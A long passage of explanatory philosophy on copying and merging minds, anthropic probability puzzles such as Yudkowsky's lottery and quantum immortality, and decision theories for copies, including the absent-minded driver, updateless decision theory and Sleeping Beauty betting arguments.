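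The reply they find most promising is to measure the well-being of person-stages instead of persons. The woman at the table then has one stage that enjoys the pie, however many people share that stage. But many people think that a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one that does the opposite, even if both contain the same amount of happiness, and simply adding up the well-being of stages would count the two lives as equally good.

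Ada faces the same choice between measures when she decides for herself. Suppose she can have either a treat worth 5 tonight or a treat worth 3 for each of the two women tomorrow. If she counts people who share her stages, tonight's treat is worth 10 and tomorrow's are worth 6 in total. If she counts stages, tonight's is worth 5 and tomorrow's are still worth 6. The second method avoids counting a single pleasure twice just because she is about to divide.

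However, it doesn't stop people from gaining claims by dividing. If we measure claims by stages, the woman at the table has no claim to extra pie this week. Next week she will have a hundred successors with separate stomachs, and if everyone at the table should get an equal share, her successors will be entitled to 100 of the 105 shares.

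## What to expect when copies are merged or deleted, from 2006

Red and Green wake in rooms of different colours, so they have different experiences. Suppose instead that the clinic makes the two rooms exactly alike, and that the women see, think and feel the same things at every moment. If they have only one experience between them, creating or deleting the second woman makes no difference to it.

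### Whether two identical brains have two experiences

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He sets personal identity aside, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

Bostrom's case for Duplication rests on what Unification would imply. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying on that ground. The implication is worse if the universe is infinite, as he thought current cosmology suggested. Random processes would then produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, whatever we do, so every possible pain would already exist and nobody could ever add to it.

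Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. Even if that is correct, some deceived observers in an infinite universe would see a reading of 3.1. Our own reading is good evidence because such observers would be rare. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of either reading occurs exactly once, so the deceived observers' experiences are no longer rare.

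Bostrom suggests that the question of how many experiences there are may get part of its content from its links to ethics and evidence. Unwelcome consequences in those areas could then count against an answer, though they don't normally show that a claim about the mind is false. He adds that if Unification is true, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight merely because a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state. The only explicit defender of Unification he could find was Zuboff, and a supporter of Duplication can easily describe Zuboff's brain-swapping case as two streams of experience that continue throughout.

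Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone pictures a plane along the middle of each wire, slides insulation in along that plane, and pulls the two halves of the computer apart. Picturing a plane changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves them after they are already independent. The second experience must therefore begin with the insulation, which lets each half respond on its own if its input changes.

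But if signals sometimes cross the insulation between the halves, there may be no sharp point at which one mind becomes two. A similar problem arises for a single computer whose parts are partly random but happen to run the whole program without an error. The more random the parts, the less reason there is to say that the computer ran the program at all. Bostrom concludes that there can be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 in this sense feels no different to the person who has it, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

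A merger is the same process in reverse. As the insulation wears away, two matching minds become one, and neither notices anything. If Duplication is true, the amount of experience halves. Duplication does not imply that Ada should expect an experience more strongly when her successors will have more of it. That further claim leads to a puzzle.

### A way to win the lottery

The artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the puzzle in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), on the forum *LessWrong*. He imagines a mind that is a computer program, which its owner can stop, copy and restart. To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit. It keeps one if they match and deletes both if they differ anywhere, so the resulting program depends equally on both copies.

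Yudkowsky assumes that three identical copies have three times as much experience as one, for a reason similar to Bostrom's. In a large enough universe, chance fluctuations of matter sometimes form a brain with your present memories (a "Boltzmann brain"). If the number of copies doesn't matter, it is hard to explain why you should expect an orderly future instead of the chaos such a brain would face.

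Suppose that Ada is now a program and follows this plan:

1. She buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, so that every ticket wins on some branch. Her chance of winning is one in a billion. She suspends her program before the draw.
2. If she loses, the computer restarts her as usual.
3. If she wins, it makes a trillion copies and runs them for ten seconds, long enough for each to see that she has won.
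4. It then suspends the copies, merges them into one program and restarts that.

Multiplying each branch's weight by the number of copies running on it shows how strongly Ada should expect to see a win.

| | Winning | Losing | Chance of seeing a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 seconds | 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 | about 1 | about 99.9% |
| After 15 seconds | 10⁻⁹ × 1 = 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | about one in a billion |

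During the ten seconds, winning has about a thousand times the weight of losing. Once the copies merge, that advantage disappears. Write W5 and W15 for having won as of 5 and 15 seconds, and L5 for having lost as of 5 seconds. The law of total probability requires

P(W15) = P(W15 | W5) · P(W5) + P(W15 | L5) · P(L5)

Merging doesn't take the prize away, so P(W15 | W5) is 1. Someone who has lost never turns out later to have won, so P(W15 | L5) is 0. The right-hand side is therefore P(W5), or about 0.999, but the table gives P(W15) as one in a billion.

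### Five ways out

Yudkowsky considers five responses and finds none satisfactory. Ada could accept that the trick works and expect to stay a winner after the merger. She could then send her future experience to a branch of her choice by briefly using some computing power. Nobody else could detect this ability, since other people would nearly always see her lose. She would also have to explain why she should expect to be the merged winner a thousand times as strongly as she expects to be in the loser's branch, when each now runs as a single program.

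When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Bostrom suggested expecting a win after five seconds and a loss after fifteen. This agrees with the table but violates the law of total probability, because Ada would expect to win and expect any win to last, yet also expect to have lost ten seconds later.

Ada could instead deny that anybody has a personal future. In five seconds there will be someone with Ada's name and memories, and there will also be Britney Spears, and on this view it makes no sense for Ada to expect to be one rather than the other. This removes the puzzle, but it also removes the basis for selfishness. Yudkowsky doubts that, if he were really selfish, he could jump off a cliff without worrying just because a different person would hit the ground. Someone who holds the passing-flame view need not deny that people have personal futures. Ada's present state causes her own later states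 and not Spears's, which may be enough to justify special concern for her own future.

If extra copies add no weight, the problem of Boltzmann brains returns, and the trick may still work. The computer could show each of the trillion winners a slightly different scene, then make them forget the differences so that their programs match again. For a few seconds there would be a trillion different experiences, which even a believer in Unification would have to count separately.

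The remaining response starts from physics. When a quantum branch splits into a trillion parts, each part has a trillionth of the branch's weight, or measure. The winning branch starts with a measure of 10⁻⁹, so each part has 10⁻²¹ and the total is still 10⁻⁹. The total also stays the same if the parts recombine, as they can in principle inside a quantum computer. Splitting and merging never change the chance of winning, so the law of total probability holds throughout. The trick therefore doesn't work with quantum branching, the only kind of branching we have much experience of.

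Yudkowsky doesn't see how to extend this to ordinary computers, whose owners can add processors, switch them off, or reassign them from one mind to another. One could stipulate that copies divide their original's weight, as Schwarz's rule for belief does, but this would be a poor measure of how much experience there is. Suppose two processors run the same program side by side, one running an uncopied mind and the other running one of a trillion copies. The second would get a trillionth of the first's weight because of its history, although both are doing exactly the same thing now. The stipulation may still give a good measure of what Ada should expect, if that is a separate question from how much experience there is.

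### Whose chance of winning?

The philosopher Katja Grace argued that they are different, using a smaller lottery with no merger. Ada has an even chance of winning. She wakes once, as a single winner or loser, and goes back to sleep. If she has won, the computer then makes four copies of her. Counting copies gives a 4/5 chance that she will be a winner at the second waking, whereas the law of total probability gives ½.

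Grace thinks the conflict depends on what "expect" means. If Ada will follow a single path, she has an even chance of winning, and each of the four winners has a one-in-eight chance of being her. Someone who wakes at the second stage without knowing the result should still be 80 per cent confident of having won. That person is probably not Ada's continuation, so the two answers concern different people. Similarly, you are more likely to come from a large family than a small one, but that doesn't mean you will have many children.

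If all the copies are equally Ada's future, she has an even chance of becoming four people, not an 80 per cent chance of becoming one of them. Finally, if the chance of winning means the proportion of her successors who have won, weighted by probability, the answer is 4/5, and this doesn't break any law of probability. The formula went wrong by using the proportion of winners at the first waking. It should have used the proportion of people awake at the second waking who have a win in their past, which is four fifths.

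This defends the consistency of Bostrom's suggestion and shows that the puzzle combines several questions, but it doesn't establish which one Ada should care about when she buys a ticket. In 2010, another writer on the forum pointed out a difficulty with the single-path answer. Suppose the clinic makes 99 copies, always from the original. If it makes them all at once, Ada has a one in a hundred chance of remaining the original. If it makes them one after another, with an even chance each time, her chance is 0.5⁹⁹, which is practically zero. It is hard to believe that a few milliseconds between copies could make so much difference. Someone who believes in a further fact about identity could reject the even chances and say that Ada always remains the original, but then copying no longer resembles a lottery.

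### Trading chocolate bars

Armstrong (2011), in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, replaced the feeling of anticipation with choices, such as whether Ada would give up one chocolate bar for a certain successor to have two. He began with his own intuitions. Before copying, he wants his future copies to do well on average. After copying, each copy cares only about itself, unless it faces deletion, in which case it cares about the copies that remain. He also assumes that people should give more credence to worlds containing more people in their present situation, a principle philosophers call the Self-Indication Assumption.

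On Yudkowsky's odds, Ada should refuse before the draw to pay one bar for a promise of two if she wins. The trade is worth 2 × 10⁻⁹ − 1, a loss of nearly a whole bar. After the draw and the copying, but before anyone looks at the result, each successor thinks the odds are a thousand to one in favor of her having won. The same trade is now worth 2 × 1,000/1,001 − 1, a gain of nearly one bar. The first Ada would pay to prevent her successors from making this trade, and they would pay to be allowed to make it, so an opponent who sold both services would profit from each.

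Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were badly wrong. A commenter defended them by comparing Ada's successors to a man who knows that he will have a nervous breakdown. For an hour he will forget what he knew and turn down good trades, so he sensibly pays someone to trade for him. But Ada's successors haven't forgotten anything about the lottery, since she didn't know the result either. The conflict comes from averaging over copies before the draw but letting the number of copies count afterwards. If she added up their chocolate instead, she would expect 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 copies to gain a bar each and one to lose a bar, so she would approve of the trade from the start. Adding would also give her reason to want enormous numbers of copies.

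### Boulders and torture

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith discussed a related apparent power as an objection to a rival principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone in some group who ever exists. Suppose Ada is the first person in history, and a boulder has a one in a million chance of leaping aside. She firmly resolves to create a billion people unless the boulder moves. If it moves, she is the only person who will ever exist. If it stays, a randomly chosen person would have about a one in a billion chance of being first. Under the principle, the odds that it will move are therefore 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, or a thousand to one in favor.

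Carlsmith takes this as a reason to reject the principle and prefers the Self-Indication Assumption. Before the draw, that assumption gives Ada no reason to expect a win, because one person is in her situation whatever the result. Her successors become confident of a win only once there are a trillion of them. They don't influence the draw, but they still disagree with her about which bets to take.

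In a comment on Yudkowsky's puzzle, Wei Dai suggested that anticipation itself was the source of the trouble. Evolution gave people a habit of anticipating their own future, which works well while nobody can copy minds, but he expected it to become harmful once somebody can. He had developed a decision theory that doesn't use anticipation, but people's preferences do use it and would be hard to translate into the theory. As an example, he asked whether someone who faces torture in an hour should make as many untortured copies of themselves as they can, to reduce how strongly they anticipate the torture.

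If the torture is worth −100 and an ordinary hour is worth 0, making 99 copies raises the average from −100 to −1, but the person in pain suffers exactly as much as before. Adding across successors avoids this result, since the total stays at −100. Copying offers a real chance of escape only if Ada will be exactly one of the hundred people and could be any of them. Even then, if she escapes, someone who would otherwise never have existed suffers in her place. The case therefore counts heavily against any rule on which Ada can improve her prospects merely by adding copies who aren't tortured.

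Dai suggested resolving such conflicts by asking which preferences evolution would favour, but found that the answer depends on which parts of reality one looks at. He had been discussing the problem with Yudkowsky and Bostrom since 1997. Twelve years after his comment, he said he knew of no significant progress on it.

### Deleting one of two sleepers

Suppose the clinic copies Ada at midnight, leaving one woman in her old body and one in a new body. At three o'clock, while both are still asleep and exactly alike, it painlessly deletes one of them. Does Ada face a 50% chance of death, certain death, or no loss at all?

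On the simple view, where identity is a further fact, Ada is one of the sleepers and nobody can tell which. If the clinic tosses a coin to choose which sleeper to delete, she has a 50% chance of dying. Someone dies either way, because the other sleeper is also a person, although she has existed for only three hours.

If people are organisms, the answer depends on which woman the clinic deletes. Deleting the one in the old body is a full death for Ada, even though the survivor has her memories. Deleting the other ends a different person and takes nothing from Ada. If a coin toss decided, Ada would again have an even chance of surviving, but this time someone who had watched the beds could say afterwards whether she had died.

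The passing-flame view rules out the half chance, because neither bed holds some hidden part of Ada that the other lacks. Her state last night caused both sleepers' states, and one of those chains continues. In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky defends a modern version he calls constant replacement, in which he stops existing at every moment and a new person takes his place. He cares about that person much as he cares about friends and loved ones, chiefly because the new person shares his projects and relationships. He would be perfectly content for someone to vaporise him and make a copy elsewhere.

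By that standard the deletion is close to no loss for Ada, because one woman will wake up and carry on her life. But Karnofsky allows that someone could accept constant replacement and also care about her future selves' existence for its own sake. If Ada did, she would count two good days tomorrow as better than one, and deletion would take one away. Bostrom's Duplication supports counting both days even if they would be exactly alike. The passing-flame view therefore leaves open whether Ada has lost nothing or lost one of two successors.

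The time of the deletion also matters. By the following evening, the woman in the new body might have made a friend or changed her mind about something, and nobody would inherit that. She would be like Parfit's dying man on Earth, whose replica will never remember his last few days.

Merging the sleepers instead would leave exactly the same woman in the morning. The only difference is that her state would depend causally on both sleepers after a merger of Yudkowsky's kind, but on only one after a deletion. Someone who holds the passing-flame view can say that two flames light the next one in a merger, while one goes out in a deletion. It is hard to see why this should matter much to Ada when both procedures produce the same person with the same memories.

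### Quantum immortality

Deletion leaves no successor, so it is unclear what an agent should expect when she is deleted on only some branches. In quantum Russian roulette, a device measures a particle and instantly kills the player if it gets one of two possible results. On the Everett interpretation, both results occur, on different branches. Euan Squires observed that there is no branch on which the player experiences being dead, so it seems that she should expect to survive however many rounds she plays. After ten rounds at even odds, the branches on which she is alive have a total weight of 1/1,024. Everett didn't write about this idea, but his biographer Eugene Shikhovtsev reports that Everett believed his theory guaranteed him immortality.

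The physicist Max Tegmark takes the argument seriously. Parfit's work supports it, since a person with one continuous successor seems to have what matters in survival, and the branch without her can look like a division that failed to produce a second person. *Forever and Again* (Turchin 2018) treats the idea as a special case of "multiverse immortality", which doesn't depend on quantum mechanics and needs only a very large universe and an account of identity on which copies count as oneself. If every state of Ada's mind continues somewhere, no single deletion ends all its continuations.

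Several defenders of Everett's theory reject the conclusion. Wallace objects that if the point is just that nobody can experience oblivion, it would apply equally in a universe with no branches, where people certainly die. David Papineau argues that a rational agent should consider every future branch, including those where she no longer exists. He cares what will happen to his garden after his death, although he won't be there to see it. He also thinks the argument mistakes the survivor's certainty after the game for certainty before it. Sean Carroll thinks that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion bad in itself, and that the branches where it happens are as real as the others. Success on one branch also doesn't compensate the people on another.

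The dispute is over how to value a branch that has no successor. Suppose Ada can have 50 for certain or play a game that gives her 100 on a branch of weight 0.1 and deletes her on a branch of weight 0.9. If deletion counts as 0, the game is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and she should refuse. If she ignores the second branch and rescales the first to a weight of 1, the game is worth 100 and she should play. The formula for successor weights can't be used to choose between these methods, because it sums over successors and the second branch has none.

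O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that rejecting quantum immortality has drawbacks. He considers only cases where death comes at the moment of branching, because with any delay a player could wonder whether she was already on a fatal branch. He thinks the derivations of quantum probabilities from rational choice can't settle the dispute, because they start from a set of possible rewards and the dispute is about whether oblivion belongs in that set. Critics of quantum immortality can add an axiom that a rational agent must count every branch, but those who like Everett's theory for its simplicity may not welcome a new basic truth about value.

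O'Brien separates the question of what will happen from the question of what a surviving successor will experience. He compares the second to asking what sort of home you could give a child if you had one, a question to which branches without a child are irrelevant. The comparison works for that question but not for deciding what to do. Someone deciding whether to have a child also has to consider life without one. Similarly, Ada can ask what she would experience if she survived the game, but when deciding whether to play, she also has to consider the branch where she dies.

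He also asks whether surviving many rounds would be evidence for Everett's theory. Papineau says no. On Everett's theory someone is certain to survive, but the player learns that she herself has survived, which is no more likely on that theory than on its rivals. O'Brien points out that Roger White uses the same reasoning against explaining the apparent fine-tuning of physical constants by a multiverse. The existence of many universes makes it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. Rejecting that kind of explanation would be a drawback for Wallace, Papineau and Carroll, who have all shown sympathy for it.

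Papineau's reasoning also requires "I am the survivor" to be new information. O'Brien argues that this statement is trivial on Parfit's or Sider's account, because nobody else is left for "I" to refer to. On Lewis's account it could be informative, because two people shared the player's earlier stages and one of them has died. O'Brien thinks this commits Papineau to a hidden essence that makes each person who she is. This claim seems too strong, since Lewis distinguishes the two people by their later stages. But critics who prefer Parfit's account, as Carroll does, can't use Lewis's reply.

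To choose between the attitudes, O'Brien imagines a world that runs on a new kind of fusion reactor. After twenty years, scientists discover that the reactors should have destroyed everything many times over, and they conclude that humanity survives only on rare branches. People are terrified at first, but the fear fades, and the next generation grows up expecting to survive. He suggests that this expectation is the one people could live with. The story is plausible as psychology, but it follows only the survivors. Any belief that leads people to take deadly risks will seem easy to live with if we ask only those who survive them. Real accidents also injure many people without killing them, so even someone who expected always to survive would have no reason to expect to survive in good health.

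### Anticipating every successor's experience

The writer Rob Bensinger defended a more general answer in 2024. He argued that a person about to have two successors should anticipate the experiences of both, but separately, as on Greaves's account, and not combined in a single viewpoint. Red and Green are equally future versions of Ada, and nothing in physics makes one of them her true successor.

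Bensinger's argument begins with a replicating machine like Parfit's, which rebuilds the traveller in a matching room on a space station. Until the copy opens the door, nothing in its brain registers whether the machine worked. Bensinger concludes that no physical difference could make the traveller's experience continue in one case and stop in the other. He compares the worry that it would stop to thinking that blank frames inserted into a film would disturb its characters. On his account, the feeling of persisting through time consists in each brain state containing memories of earlier ones. When he is hungry and plans a sandwich, one state makes the plan, another opens the fridge, and a third eats.

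This is close to the passing-flame view, except that Bensinger holds that causal relations matter only through the brain states they produce. If so, a brain in a distant galaxy that matched Ada's next state by chance would be as much her future as the woman who wakes in the clinic. One commenter objected that in a very large universe we should then be surprised to keep finding ourselves in an orderly world, which is the problem of Boltzmann brains again. Requiring each state to cause the next would exclude these chance duplicates, but what Ada should anticipate would then depend on more than the match between brain states.

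Another commenter asked why, if nothing beyond a brain state makes an experience one's own, Ada shouldn't anticipate everybody's experiences. Bensinger can answer that only her successors remember being her. Others doubted that copying a brain's pattern into a computer would preserve consciousness. A program might replace parts of the copied mind with faster ones that behave the same way, and eventually only the behaviour might be left. But Bensinger's answer about two successors could be right even if uploading minds doesn't work.

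The word "should" in "should anticipate" also needs explaining. A commenter imagined a student who is about to be copied so that one successor can take a physics exam while the other takes a chemistry exam. She should clearly study both subjects. That fits Bensinger's answer, but it also follows from her wanting both successors to do well, without any claim about what she will experience.

His answer is least helpful when the successors' shares are unequal. One critic described a quantum coin so biased that the odds of heads are one to 2^1,000,000. A successor who sees heads will still exist, so Ada should apparently anticipate seeing heads as well as tails. Dai told Bensinger that he still found the puzzles about copying and anticipation in Yudkowsky's lottery mysterious. Ada would anticipate both winning and losing whether or not the computer made a trillion copies, and she would still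 need a way to weight the two before deciding whether to buy a ticket.

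## Choosing one policy for all successors, since 2009

Suppose the clinic lets either woman cancel Ada's deal in the morning, before anyone gains or loses. Tonight Ada divides her concern equally between them, so the deal is worth 1 unit to her and she takes it. Then Red wakes and sees red walls. If she now cares only about herself, the deal is worth −1 unit to her, and she would give up any amount under 1 unit to cancel it. Green, if she also cares only about herself, would give up any amount under 3 units to keep it.

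Ada knew last night that the woman in the red room would lose by the deal and want to cancel it. Red has since learned that she is that woman, but nothing new about the world as a whole. The copying hasn't changed anybody's character either. Ada, Red and Green could all describe their aim as "I want my own future to go well", but which outcome this favours depends on who says it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares copies of a selfish person to two nationalists in different places who both believe in "my country right or wrong".

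The conflict can leave both women worse off. Suppose Ada agrees that each of her successors will pay the clinic 0.4 for the deal, which leaves it worth 0.6 to her. In the morning the clinic offers to cancel it for another 0.9. Red accepts, since she would rather be down 1.3 than 1.4. Green loses her gain and is down 0.4. If Ada foresees this, she will turn down the deal, even though she thought it worth having.

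None of this happens while the lights are off, because neither woman knows which room she is in, so each still values the deal at 1. Each would even pay to lose the right to cancel, because Red will use it once the lights come on, and then neither woman will gain anything.

### Three responses

Before she goes to sleep, Ada could bind herself by giving up the right to cancel. This works if she foresees the problem and the clinic offers a binding contract. Philosophers disagree about whether her case counts against a theory of choice if she can't sign one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. They argued that a disaster that strikes only such agents doesn't count against the theory. If they are right, Red's cancellation shows only that Ada needed a contract. Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding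 and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

Another response is for Ada to have aims she can state without using "I". If she wants things to go well for everyone who continues from Ada, both women will wake with that same aim. Red will weigh her loss of 1 against Green's gain of 3 and keep the deal. This removes the conflict, but it is hard on Red, who bears the whole loss and may never meet Green.

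Finally, Ada could accept that Red will want to cancel, and hold that neither of them is making a mistake. If a father signs a contract on behalf of his two young daughters and one of them wants to get out of it when she grows up, he has no grounds for calling her irrational. On this view, Ada should predict what Red will do and plan around it, as she would with anybody else.

### The absent-minded driver

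Game theorists had already found a conflict between planning and acting in a case with one person whose preferences never change. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

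If the driver can't leave the choice to chance, he has two plans. Planning to exit takes him off at the first exit, which is worth 0, and planning to continue takes him to the motel, which is worth 1, so he plans to continue. On the road, he thinks that any exit he reaches is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. But if he is someone who leaves at exits, he can't have passed the first one, so this must be the first exit and he ought to continue.

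Tossing a coin at each exit would do better than either plan. If he continues with probability p each time, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. A driver with this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at any exit he should be 60 per cent confident that it is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders what p should be, both here and at any later exit. The value is

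0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = ⅓. He now wants to leave with probability ⅔, twice as often as he planned. The only plan he would never want to revise is to leave with probability 5/9. From the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

The driver learns nothing by reaching an exit, because he was certain to reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the clash disappears if he treats himself at the other exit as a "twin-self" who will keep to the plan whatever he does now. Leaving is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein took no firm view on whether he should think this way, but they thought it obvious that he should keep to the best plan. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has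 different things to consider in the bar and on the road, and that this is not a paradox.

The driver at his two exits resembles two successors who can't tell which of them they are, except that both work for the same man's payoff. So even if Red and Green share an aim, they may not act as Ada planned. Their choices can also depend on whether each thinks that her choice settles the other's. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of such cases, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose many agents share its interests. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that teams and AI agents should judge their actions from the planning perspective, by the effect on the value of the whole plan.

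### Updateless decision theory

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a theory on *LessWrong* that makes the planning perspective basic. He described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai wrote with an artificial agent in mind, one that can inspect its own program, but the procedure applies to anyone whose way of deciding is a function from inputs to outputs. The input is everything the agent remembers and perceives. In outline, the agent does the following:

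1. It starts with a list of ways the world might be, a probability for each, and a value for each possible history.
2. Given its present input, it considers each possible output in turn. It works out what would happen in every world if its way of deciding gave that output for that input. This includes what any copy of it would do, and what anybody who can predict it would predict.
3. It chooses the output with the highest expected value, using the probabilities it started with.

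Dai's agent considers every world, including those that conflict with its input, which an agent that updates would discard. But a world in which its output makes no difference adds the same amount to every option and so does not affect the choice. In everyday cases, the agent therefore acts as if it had updated. In Dai's example, an agent guessing the colours of balls as they are drawn from an urn does best by adjusting its guesses to the balls that are left, as ordinary conditioning requires.

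The two approaches give different answers in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Dai's agent, which begins with $100, pays because the expected value of paying is ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, while the value of refusing is $100.

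The 2009 version chooses an output for one input at a time. This causes trouble if Red and Green will each get a prize for pressing different buttons and nothing for pressing the same one. To find the best response to red walls, Red has to guess how she would respond to green ones, and Green has the same problem in reverse. Dai's later version chooses a response to every input at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula as

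EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a complete rule that assigns an output to every input, the sum runs over every possible history E, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the best rule once and then applies it to whatever input arrives. "Press left if the walls are red and right if they are green" is one such rule. Its mirror image is just as good, but two women who reason alike will break the tie in the same way.

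A rule chosen like this is an updateless policy. In Ada's case, the rule "keep the deal in either room" is worth 1 if the two women have equal shares of her concern, and any rule that cancels in one of the rooms is worth 0. When Red sees the red walls, she knows which part of the rule applies to her, but she doesn't treat this as a reason to choose a new rule. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up this attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

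### One bet under different values

Armstrong applies a similar method to Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. His anthropic decision theory uses only the coin's ordinary probability of one half, Beauty's values, and the fact that identical agents facing the same choice will choose the same way. It does not assign a probability to its being Monday, or any other probability to heads.

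At every waking, someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose its price is £x. If she cares about the total gain over all her wakings, buying it is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, and she should buy only below 50p.

Selfishness is harder to define. Suppose Beauty and Snow White are different people but otherwise identical. Both wake after tails, but only one wakes after heads, and it is equally likely to be either. Beauty might care only about Beauty and place no value on a world where Snow White wakes alone, which Armstrong calls physical selfishness. Or she might care about whichever woman wakes after heads, because that woman is psychologically just like her, but care only about herself when both wake. Armstrong calls this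 psychological selfishness. The table shows the results at a price of 60p.

| Beauty's values | Heads, she wakes (¼) | Heads, Snow White wakes (¼) | Tails, both wake (½) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −60p | −60p | +80p | +10p |
| Average | −60p | −60p | +40p | −10p |
| Physically selfish | −60p | 0 | +40p | +5p |
| Psychologically selfish | −60p | −60p | +40p | −10p |

Two women who agree about all the facts, including the coin's chances, can therefore rationally make different choices. Someone who only watched them bet might take the woman with total values for a thirder and the woman with average values for a halfer, although they differ only in how they count gains. The second woman's choice also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she averages over her successors and ten other people, the highest price she should pay rises from 50p to about 65p.

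To get these results, Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later choice, unless she will forget the commitment or her preferences will have changed by then. Selfish copies can't commit in this way, because each wants the gains for herself. For them he adds the principle that agents should make the same choice in any two problems that offer the same payoffs for the same possible combinations of choices. He concedes that some decision theorists will object, because this lets each woman treat the other's choice as tied to her own. He suggests regarding the principle as a deal that selfish agents would like everybody to keep.

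### Betting arguments

The objection would come from causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about. Evidential decision theorists also count what an act is evidence for. When Beauty buys a coupon, she has good evidence that she buys one at any other waking too. An evidential theorist therefore doubles the gain after tails, and a causal theorist doesn't. If Beauty keeps all her winnings in one purse, the most she will pay for the coupon depends on both her credence in heads and her decision theory:

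| | Credence ½ in heads | Credence ⅓ in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 50p | 67p |
| Evidential | 67p | 80p |

On Sunday, she would want herself to pay up to 67p. Two of the four combinations match that plan. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) uses betting arguments and accuracy measures to argue that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers.

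Briggs's proof that both are safe from sure losses turns on a simple fact, which Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains. Let Cr(W) be the halfer's credence in a world W, N the number of wakings there, and X what Beauty gains from the bet each time she accepts it. An evidential halfer multiplies X by N because she expects to accept at every waking. A causal thirder leaves X alone, but her credence in W is larger in proportion to N. Both accept the bet if

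Σ Cr(W) · N · X > 0

An evidential thirder multiplies by N twice, so she pays too much. A causal halfer never multiplies by N, and Christopher Hitchcock showed how to exploit her. On Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking she pays 10 for a ticket that pays 20 if it landed heads. After heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and after tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way. An evidential halfer would refuse the tickets offered at wakings, because she would value buying them at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

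The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, which isn't true of Red and Green once the lights are on. Conitzer shows that when the information can differ, evidential theorists can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they favour halves or thirds. In his example, Beauty wakes on both days, and two coins decide the colours of her rooms. One makes Monday's room white or black, and the other makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

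| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Ticket on waking | −24 | +9 twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

If she wakes in a white room, it may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Conitzer thinks halfers and thirders should agree that these three cases are equally likely. A causal theorist values the second ticket at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential theorist takes her choice as evidence of what she does in black rooms too, so she values the ticket at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and buys it. She reasons the same way in a black room, and she is certain to lose 2.

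According to Conitzer, she goes wrong by counting only some of the black rooms. Buying in a black room costs her 24 if Tuesday's room is grey, but she sees white walls, which rule that case out, so her calculation includes only the black rooms where the ticket wins. She could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer replies that a brain examination might have shown her that colour doesn't influence how she decides.

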